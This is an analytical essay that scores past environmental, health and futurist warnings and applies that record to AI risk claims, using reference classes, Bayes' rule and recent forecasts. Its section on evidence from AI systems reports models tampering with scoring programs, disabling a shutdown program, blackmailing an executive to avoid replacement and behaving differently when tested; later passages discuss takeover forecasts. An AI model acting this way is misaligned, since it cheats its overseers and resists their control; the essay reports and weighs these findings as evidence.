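### Causes, amounts and dates

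Hazard claims did far better than claims about size or date. Among the tested claims, 12 of 15 hazard claims came true or warned of a harm that was averted, compared with 2 of 19 claims about size or date. The gap remains if averted harms count as failures, with hazard claims still scoring 8 out of 15. All eight groups include a size or date claim that failed, so one bad book does not explain the gap.

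Some of the gap is a matter of logic. A famine in the 1970s cannot be more likely than a famine at some point, so adding a date makes a claim easier to get wrong. Hazard claims can also be so vague that they could hardly be wrong. For example, the privacy writers never said how many records would count as "far more".

The verdicts also have no category for harm that turns out worse than predicted, so a count of failed warnings leaves out the scientists' failure to foresee the Antarctic ozone hole.

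### Measured effects and extended trends

All nine claims that had observed evidence and a settled outcome were borne out or averted, as were 5 of the 16 claims that came from argument alone. None of the nine trend claims with a settled outcome was borne out or averted.

This pattern is too neat to trust fully, because anyone who sorts evidence after learning the outcome will be tempted to call the good evidence "observed". Carson's prediction about resistant insects relied on a rising count of species, which is also a trend, and global warming is a trend too. Moving both into the trend category gives trends 2 hits out of 11. Pusztai's flawed experiment on rats could also count as an observation, which would give observed evidence its first failure.

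Warnings based on trends still did badly, and the two exceptions, insecticide resistance and global warming, suggest why. Insects keep evolving resistance for as long as people spray them, and carbon dioxide traps heat regardless of what people believe. Population growth and the demand for food and land depended on how many children people had and how they farmed, and both changed. Ehrlich and von Foerster could measure how fast the population was growing, but they could not tell from that how long the growth would last.

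Most of the observed claims are about hazards and most of the trend claims are about size or date, so these two patterns are partly the same. Only the claims from argument include plenty of both kinds. Among these, hazard claims scored 5 out of 7 and size or date claims scored 0 out of 9, so better evidence cannot be the only reason hazard claims did well.

### Where eight groups are too few

All four averted harms were predicted in conditional warnings, as they had to be, because a harm counts as averted only if the warning named an action. Ehrlich's and Rifkin's unconditional predictions failed, but so did Snow's conditional one, and the unconditional prediction that insects would become more resistant came true. Many authors also mixed conditional and unconditional wording, which makes the other warnings in the table hard to classify.

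People seem more likely to act on a warning when the remedy is cheap. CFCs had cheap substitutes, unlike fossil fuels. Newer insecticides were already replacing DDT, and not building a databank cost nothing. But companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the year 2000 bug, perhaps because each was mostly protecting itself. And few Indian farmers planted some ordinary cotton as a refuge, although this was a fairly simple way to slow resistance in pests. With two exceptions among about half a dozen cases, low cost is only a plausible influence.

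Claims in the same group share authors, evidence and events, so the forty claims are not forty independent tests. If eight independent warnings had produced four hits, the true hit rate could easily be anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent. A better estimate requires more cases, which several people have tried to collect.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner identified 88 health and environmental warnings that critics had called false or excessive, and checked each against scientific reviews. Hansen and Tickner later described the results for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and judged only four of the 88 to be false alarms.

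The definition requires that regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and that later evidence gives at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. All other cases went into another category.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
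| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that does not seem to occur in people. American regulators held back approvals for irradiated food for years, though reviews later found it safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize, expecting southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest again. The blight did return, but it did much less damage than expected.

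The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. Their virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million Americans got the vaccine. No epidemic came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme in December after reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

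The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. A 6 per cent chance of a similar pandemic would have justified the money, if the vaccine had prevented all the harm. Ford's advisers were wrong about the epidemic, but that does not make the decision foolish. It is harder to defend how they dismissed one expert's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. They had a reason to reject it, because the vaccine had reached most people too late in 1957, but they never discussed the idea properly.

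The rate of false alarms, four out of 88, is low largely because of how a false alarm is defined. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and reduced vaccination in Britain, but the definition excludes it because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false and dropping the 32 uncertain cases would raise the rate from 5 to 27 per cent, though some of those 11 alarms may have been sound.

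Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers were also too quick to call risks real. In his view, they treated disputed statistical links as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort the cases differently.

Most of the 88 cases came from a few critics' books and lists, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Critics had listed ozone depletion and global warming as false alarms, so the study is good evidence against trusting such lists. It is weaker evidence for Hansen and Tickner's wider conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, because they did not collect missed dangers in the same way.

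Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a less one-sided sample used by the sociologist Allan Mazur. He took 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s, and judged 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) valid. Because he assessed whether each threat was real, his figure is fairly compared with the 80 per cent for hazard claims in the table of forty.

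Mazur found that a warning was more likely to be valid if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from an official or a campaigner. The prominence of newspaper coverage made no difference. Carson doesn't fit this pattern well, since she was writing as a journalist and a citizen. Researchers also disagree about individual cases. Mazur counted a scare about weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner think the evidence is still uncertain.

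### Scoring the futurists

Other people have scored predictions in general, including optimistic ones. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for predicting the future correctly. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions involving technology and marked each as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss).

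Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports results for predictions with horizons of at least 30 years. Its percentages exclude ambiguous cases and near misses, which are counted as wrong in the last column.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's percentage | Stricter percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
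| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected cars to be giving way to vehicles that hovered a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought being right a third to a half of the time was fine for writers making casual guesses. He had a stake in the answer, because he had been arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) gave Arb's own verdict that the writers were neither great nor terrible.

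The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher on the futurists he took from a list on Wikipedia. None whose predictions he could properly assess scored above 10 per cent. He gave Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent.

Part of the disagreement is about near misses, which Luu counted as wrong. But doing the same for the three novelists lowers their scores by only 3 to 9 percentage points, as the stricter column in the table shows. Luu also refused to score statements that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove them false, while Arb marked some of these as right. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of people. Luu's futurists became known for bold visions of rapid change, and he agreed that the three novelists would still beat them under stricter scoring.

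Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring method. His supporters claim that 86 per cent of his predictions came true. Luu checked a list that one of them had cited, found 59 predictions he could score, and counted four as right. Karnofsky relied on volunteers who had scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They found about as many true as false for 2009, but nearly three times as many false as true for 2019, counting weakly true as true and weakly false as false. Luu objected that the volunteers had chosen which predictions to score, so adding up their votes does not give the share that came true.

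Scorers can disagree even when they use similar rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score predictions from one of Asimov's articles using roughly Arb's method. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out, and its scores were generally lower.

A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild forecasts. Heinlein got only one of his 17 hardest predictions right, and some of his successes were safe predictions, such as that nobody would travel through time.

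A hit rate also doesn't measure calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. About 45 per cent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, came true. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90 to 95 per cent confident. If he is right, they were badly overconfident, even though 45 per cent might be a respectable hit rate for difficult questions. Karnofsky also distinguishes hit rates from calibration, and the distinction applies to Snow's "certainty" too.

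Luu's and Mazur's results agree on which forecasters to trust. The forecasters Luu rated highly knew their subjects in detail, while those who applied one big idea to everything did badly. However, Luu picked the good forecasters from memory because he already thought they had done well.

### The warnings that nobody counts

Nobody has a complete list of warnings, so nobody knows whether the famous ones make warnings look more or less accurate than they were. Suppose that 20 out of 100 warnings are right. If ten of the right ones become famous because they lead to laws, and ten of the wrong ones become famous because they are embarrassing, then half of the famous warnings are right, compared with a fifth of all warnings. If embarrassment made more warnings famous than laws did, the famous ones could instead make warnings look less accurate than they were.

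In the 1950s, American towns began adding fluoride to drinking water to protect teeth, and protesters warned that it would slowly poison people. When towns held a vote, the protesters usually won. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, points out that their arguments were very like Rachel Carson's in *Silent Spring*, since they too feared that small doses of a known poison would build up in the food chain and cause cancer. He thinks health officials were reckless to promote fluoride on the evidence they had in 1951, although later studies made a better case that it was safe. People now remember *Silent Spring* as a turning point, but they have half forgotten the fluoride protesters or think of them as cranks.

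Some true warnings are missing from the famous list because hardly anyone acted on them. In 1925 senior public health scientists in the United States warned about adding lead to petrol. The industry then controlled almost all the research on leaded petrol until the 1970s, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. Adding these two warnings to the table would give hazard claims two more hits.

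The agency's examples have the opposite bias to the critics' lists. Only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action, mainly because its editors were looking for warnings that people had ignored. For an earlier volume, they asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Combining the two collections would not produce a fair sample, because the critics chose alarms they thought were false and the editors chose dangers they knew were real.

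Even a complete count of warnings would leave out harms that came without one. Companies sold PFAS, a family of extremely long-lasting chemicals, for about half a century before most people had heard of them, and no popular warning comparable to *Silent Spring* preceded the harm. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) blames such failures partly on regulators who abandoned an earlier, more precautionary approach.

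A warning can also leave out a larger, related danger. From 1925 the American doctor Harrison Martland showed that tiny amounts of radium were killing women who had painted watch dials with it. He later warned the public about quacks who sold radioactive water, but not about his colleagues' use of radiation. In 1944 doctors used X-rays to shrink the young Allan Mazur's infected tonsils, as they did for thousands of other children. Decades later researchers found that the treatment caused thyroid cancer.

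## What the record says about AI risk claims

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often cite the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted and the year 2000 bug. A list of failures proves little, since other warnings came true. A better argument behind such lists would still have some force even if half of all past warnings had been right.

### The argument from false alarms

The political scientist John Mueller thinks people exaggerated the danger of nuclear war, and he now says the same about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists prominent people who, after each world war, expected civilisation to end, followed by alarms about Japan, China and terrorism. Mueller argues that alarmists moved on to another threat as each one faded, and that AI is the only one they have left.

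James Lewis of CSIS, a think tank in Washington, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He suggests that these panics recur because decades of films about nuclear war taught people to expect disaster from other technologies too, and because frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in *Palladium* magazine, dates the first widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War, and describes a succession of such fears since.

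If people raise the alarm about every powerful technology, whether or not it is dangerous, then the alarm about AI is little reason to believe that AI is dangerous. Some of their warnings would still be correct, but others would soon stop responding to them.

Some of the sceptics' examples are weaker than they look. Mueller presents British leader Stanley Baldwin's prediction that the next war would wipe out European civilisation as a fear of chemical weapons, but a longer quotation in Palladium shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft. Bombers later destroyed large parts of many cities, so Baldwin identified a real hazard but overestimated its size. Lewis mocks a forecast made in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because COVID-19 killed 7 million, but that figure includes only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic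 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares AI forecasts to *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, which also relied on exponential growth, and says that charts and simulations make such predictions look more objective than they are. His main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. He thinks its predictions mostly describe what engineers and executives were already planning. "They are design documents, not forecasts," he writes. If the predictions come true, that may only mean that companies spent trillions of dollars doing what they had said they would do.

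This is a good reason to give forecasters less credit for predicting what companies will build. But it doesn't mean people are safe, and Recht himself says they should be scared of what the companies want. It also doesn't apply to predictions that companies will lose control of their AI, because forecasters couldn't have taken those from the companies' published plans.

### Replies to the argument

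In 2024 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to someone's argument that AI would be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. Alexander compared this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander's more serious point was about how people choose examples. Everyone already knows that some fears were groundless, so an example someone searched for adds almost nothing, though one picked at random would add a little. People also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To use the record against AI warnings, sceptics would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points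 out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but one expert's mistake about physics is very weak evidence about whether AI will become dangerous.

Alexander's reply refutes the argument from coffee, but not the argument that alarms are too common to mean much. Mazur's sample of health controversies is a better answer to the second argument. He judged more than half of the warnings valid, which suggests that people do not raise alarms about health at random.

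Sceptics can answer that ordinary health scares are irrelevant, and that every warning of the end of civilisation has been false. The forum post *Memetic Judo #1* replies that an extinction warning can come true only once, so any list of such warnings that people can read will contain only false alarms.

As with nuclear war, humanity's survival is good evidence only against very high risks. If ten feared technologies had each had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving them all. If each had had a 1 per cent chance, humanity's chance of survival would have been about 90 per cent.

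AI warnings also have more support from experts than most earlier doomsday warnings. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court, fearing it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists who had examined the question agreed that it was safe. Experts have reached no such agreement about AI, and in 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

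The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes their predictions less reliable. A forecaster's field of expertise also matters. Molina and Rowland were chemists warning about a chemical reaction, but Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies, and his warning about farming was outside his field. AI researchers know a lot about what their systems may soon be able to do, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how armies, governments and markets would respond, and they have no special knowledge of that.

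### How much the starting point matters

Bayes' rule is a way to combine the historical record with evidence about AI itself:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The prior odds are the odds before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are those after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

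A common way to choose the prior odds is to pick a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar, and use its base rate, or how often the outcome happened in that set. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried many reference classes for the claim that AI more intelligent than people will cause human extinction by 2070, and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

One class is inventions that people found threatening. None has wiped out humanity, but that does not prove that the risk is zero. A standard correction adds half a disaster and half a survival to the record. With 81 threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5/82, or 0.6 per cent. With only seven inventions it would be about 6 per cent, so even within this class the estimate depends on which inventions count as threatening.

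Another class is species that lived alongside a newly arrived, more intelligent one, as mammoths did with humans. Estimates of the share that died out range from zero to 67 per cent, and Freitas Groff's weighted average is 6.7 per cent.

The table shows the probability of extinction for each starting probability and strength of evidence. For example, a starting probability of 6.7 per cent is equivalent to odds of 0.072. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 0.72, which is a probability of 0.72/1.72, or 42 per cent.

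| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Starting from threatening inventions | Starting from more intelligent species |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (evidence against) | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 1 (no useful evidence) | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 6% | 42% |
| 100 | 38% | 88% |

Changing the reference class multiplies the odds by about 12. Two people who agree on all the evidence about AI could therefore reach different estimates of the risk, one at 6 per cent and the other at 42 per cent.

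Neither class matches AI well. Unlike AI, inventions such as the railway did not make plans. People also design AI systems and can test them before release, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet, which in effect places it in the first column.

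Disasters that fall short of extinction have happened before and can be counted. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's people within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. The rate for events that killed 10 per cent is about 0.2 per cent a year, which implies about a 2 per cent chance in any decade. All the events were epidemics, wars or famines. An AI system could contribute to any of these, but the figures cover every cause, so an estimate of the risk from a new technology alone should start lower.

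AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI has no reference class. That is a fair conclusion when estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. But it counts equally against the sceptics, because Mueller and Lewis also use a reference class when they infer from a list of past alarms that AI is safe. The lower starting point of 0.6 per cent is also not very comforting, since few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

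### Evidence from AI systems

Warnings about AI are evidence of danger only if people would be less likely to give them when there was no danger. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that leading researchers would raise the alarm if AI were dangerous. A sceptic might think there is an 80 per cent chance that they would do so even if it were not, which makes the likelihood ratio 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who trusts the researchers more might put the chance of a false alarm at 20 per cent, which gives a ratio of 4.5. Anyone who based their initial estimate of the risk on inventions that people found threatening has already taken the alarm into account and should not count it again.

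The behavior of AI systems is better evidence, because people predicted some of it. Wiener feared machines that would follow their instructions literally instead of doing what people wanted. Later writers expected that AI trained to get high scores would learn to cheat, and that a system with a goal would resist being switched off because it could not reach the goal once it was off.

Researchers have now seen small versions of all of these. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts on one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the program that measured its results. Palisade Research told o3 to allow itself to be shut down, and in 7 of 100 trials the model disabled the shutdown program anyway. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an invented firm's email. When the emails showed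 that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, the model tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials.

These tests were artificial. Anthropic designed the story so that the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced, and said it knew of no such case in real use. Through training, OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the rate at which o3 secretly broke rules in their tests from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, although the model also became more likely to notice it was being tested. Newer systems still have the problem. According to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic "cheat far less than rivals" in tests published in December 2026.

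Misbehaviour of this kind should raise estimates of the danger, but not by much. Suppose there was a 95 per cent chance of seeing it if people will eventually lose control of AI, and a 60 per cent chance if they will fix the problem. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6. If researchers had looked hard and found nothing, the ratio would have been 0.05/0.4, or one-eighth, which would have been strong evidence against the danger. Similar behaviour outside tests would raise the estimate more, especially if it got worse as models became more capable and developers' fixes stopped working. There would be good reason to lower the estimate if more capable models misbehaved less even when they could not detect monitoring.

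The large harms people warned of have not happened. No AI system is known to have seized power or killed large numbers of people, and nobody has traced an epidemic to a germ designed with AI. But few people who warn of human extinction predicted it by 2026, so the fact that it hasn't happened is little evidence against their warnings. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators feared a flood of convincing fake videos. Meta reported afterwards that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

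In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee who had said that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejects that forecast. Marcus points out that AI is already causing smaller harms, and argues that the constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse.

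### How earlier AI predictions turned out

The founders of AI research expected much faster progress than occurred. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original wording of many of their forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. He expected this brain to design better machines, which would then take over all the problems of science. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

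All of these dates were too early, though writers often make the record look worse than it was. Simon also said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, including those that involved dealing with people face to face. The most extreme forecast appeared in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other obvious errors.

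Other computer scientists were more cautious. A 1972 survey of 67 of them found that 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42 per cent, correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

Many recent forecasts have erred the other way, by underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-term questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the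 actual results an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. This counts against Ball's view that people in the field are the less reliable judges, at least of what AI will be able to do.

The participants expected far more progress than occurred in cheap green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Those who did well on the short-term questions gave much the same estimates of long-term risk as those who did badly, so accuracy on those questions does not help readers decide whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

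Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, most of them worried about AI, predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Their predictions were more accurate than the earlier group's.

| Question | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
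| Score on professional hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but it did. So these forecasters, who were unusually worried, underestimated the commercial success of AI and one of its dangers, and overestimated how much the public would care.

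Some recent predictions overestimated how quickly AI would affect the world. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 hospitals were still short of radiologists. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. The company released it nine months later because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Recent predictions of AI test scores have been accurate or too cautious, but predictions of AI's effects on the world have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

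### Two views from November 2026

On 10 November 2026 two groups published very different accounts of what to expect from AI. One was *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It forecasts that 2027 will probably bring AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

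Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up was due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They concluded that the model was wrong, but could not say for certain why.

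The group has changed its dates several times. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for an easier milestone, AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates had hardly moved and that the group felt somewhat more confident. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but a jump this large, three months after the group had grown more confident, suggests that the new dates are very uncertain too.

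Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the typical date was February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from the same company and extend a short recent trend.

Only 2 of the 19 tested claims about size or date in the table of forty were hits. Someone who started from that record would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8.5 to give the forecast even odds. METR's estimate might be strong enough evidence, since its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data. Other predictions about AI progress are also a fairer comparison for the forecast, and those have recently tended to be too cautious.

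The forecast is about what AI will be able to do. The separate warning is that companies are not on track to make such a system reliably do what they intend, so using it to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think the pace of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. Even if AI found promising drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies found quicker ways to test the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked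 answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They want society to put much more effort into resilience, so that it can cope with harm from AI even when attempts to control the models fail.

Both groups take AI seriously, but they disagree, mainly about whether success at tasks with checkable results will carry over to research and then to the rest of the economy. Much of this should be clear by the end of 2027. If AI agents still can't produce research that experts accept by then, the first group will have been wrong about the date. If agents are running most of a leading company's research, Kapoor and colleagues will have underestimated them, though they could still be right about the rest of the economy.

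A deliberate slowdown in AI development would make the forecast's 2027 date harder to judge. According to a summary by AI Forecast Ledger, Ars Technica reported in late November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement. If enough companies do the same, the forecast's condition will no longer hold, and it will not count against the forecast if the predicted events do not happen in 2027.

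### The most similar past cases

| Claim about AI | Most similar past case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take over AI research in 2027 | Dates for collapse taken from *The Limits to Growth* | Companies are trying to make it happen, and the date is close |
| AI will cause mass unemployment | The Triple Revolution memorandum | AI may learn new kinds of work as fast as employers create them |
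| Organisations will limit how fast AI changes society | The automation commission of 1966 | People have adopted AI much faster than earlier computers |
| AI will help small groups make biological weapons | Bill Joy's warning about self-copying technologies | Joy was worried about tools that mostly did not exist yet |
| AI will disobey the people who run it | The scientists' warning about recombinant DNA | Bacteria could not recognise a test |
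| AI will wipe out humanity | Russell's odds on nuclear war | Bombs had already destroyed two cities |

The comparison with recombinant DNA is the most useful, because in both cases the people doing the work raised the alarm. Rowe and Martin's mice stayed healthy after eating engineered bacteria, which was good evidence of safety because bacteria can't detect a test and behave better during it. An AI model might, so a good result is less reassuring. Pausing would also be harder than it was in 1974, because AI companies would risk losing a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year to competitors, while the biologists risked their grants.

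The year 2000 bug is a common but poor comparison for AI risk. Programmers knew what the fault was, how to fix it and when they had to finish. Nobody has yet demonstrated a reliable way to get an AI system to do what its makers want when it is more capable than they are.

Warnings about nuclear war are the closest match to AI risk claims in the size of the predicted harm, but they rested on different evidence. People in 1963 knew that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities, but not whether anyone would use them. The AI systems that might destroy humanity do not exist yet, so the claim that they would still rests on argument, as Drexler's warning about grey goo did. On the other hand, governments were trying to avoid a nuclear war, while AI companies are trying to build the systems that the warnings are about.

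## How to state a warning about AI

In the table of forty warnings, claims about hazards did far better than claims about size or date. Someone who warns about AI should therefore state the hazard, its size and its date separately, with a level of confidence for each, so that a wrong date does not discredit a sound claim about the cause. A warning also needs a condition and a remedy.

One drawback of separating the hazard claim from the date is that a forecaster whose date has passed can fall back on the hazard claim forever, as Ehrlich did. The forecaster therefore also needs to state what evidence would show the hazard claim to be wrong.

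### One sentence from November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a lecture in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence. He thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". This was clearer than his warning two months earlier of "meaningful risk" in "the very near term", quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

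The new sentence has a date, but readers could interpret "high" very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Christiano then explained what he meant by a takeover, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

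A week later, he said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went at full speed without precautions. These figures are consistent, because an even chance over three years is about 21 per cent a year if the yearly risk is constant (1 − 0.5^(1/3)).

| Part | What Christiano specified | What he left open |
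|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI systems pursue goals and nobody can stop them | How anyone would recognise a partial takeover |
| Size | People lose control of their future, and many may die | How many |
| Date | By November 2029, with some risk within 6 to 12 months | How the risk grows from year to year |
| Probability | About even at full speed | The figure if governments slow development |
| Condition | Development continues as fast as possible | How much slowing would count |
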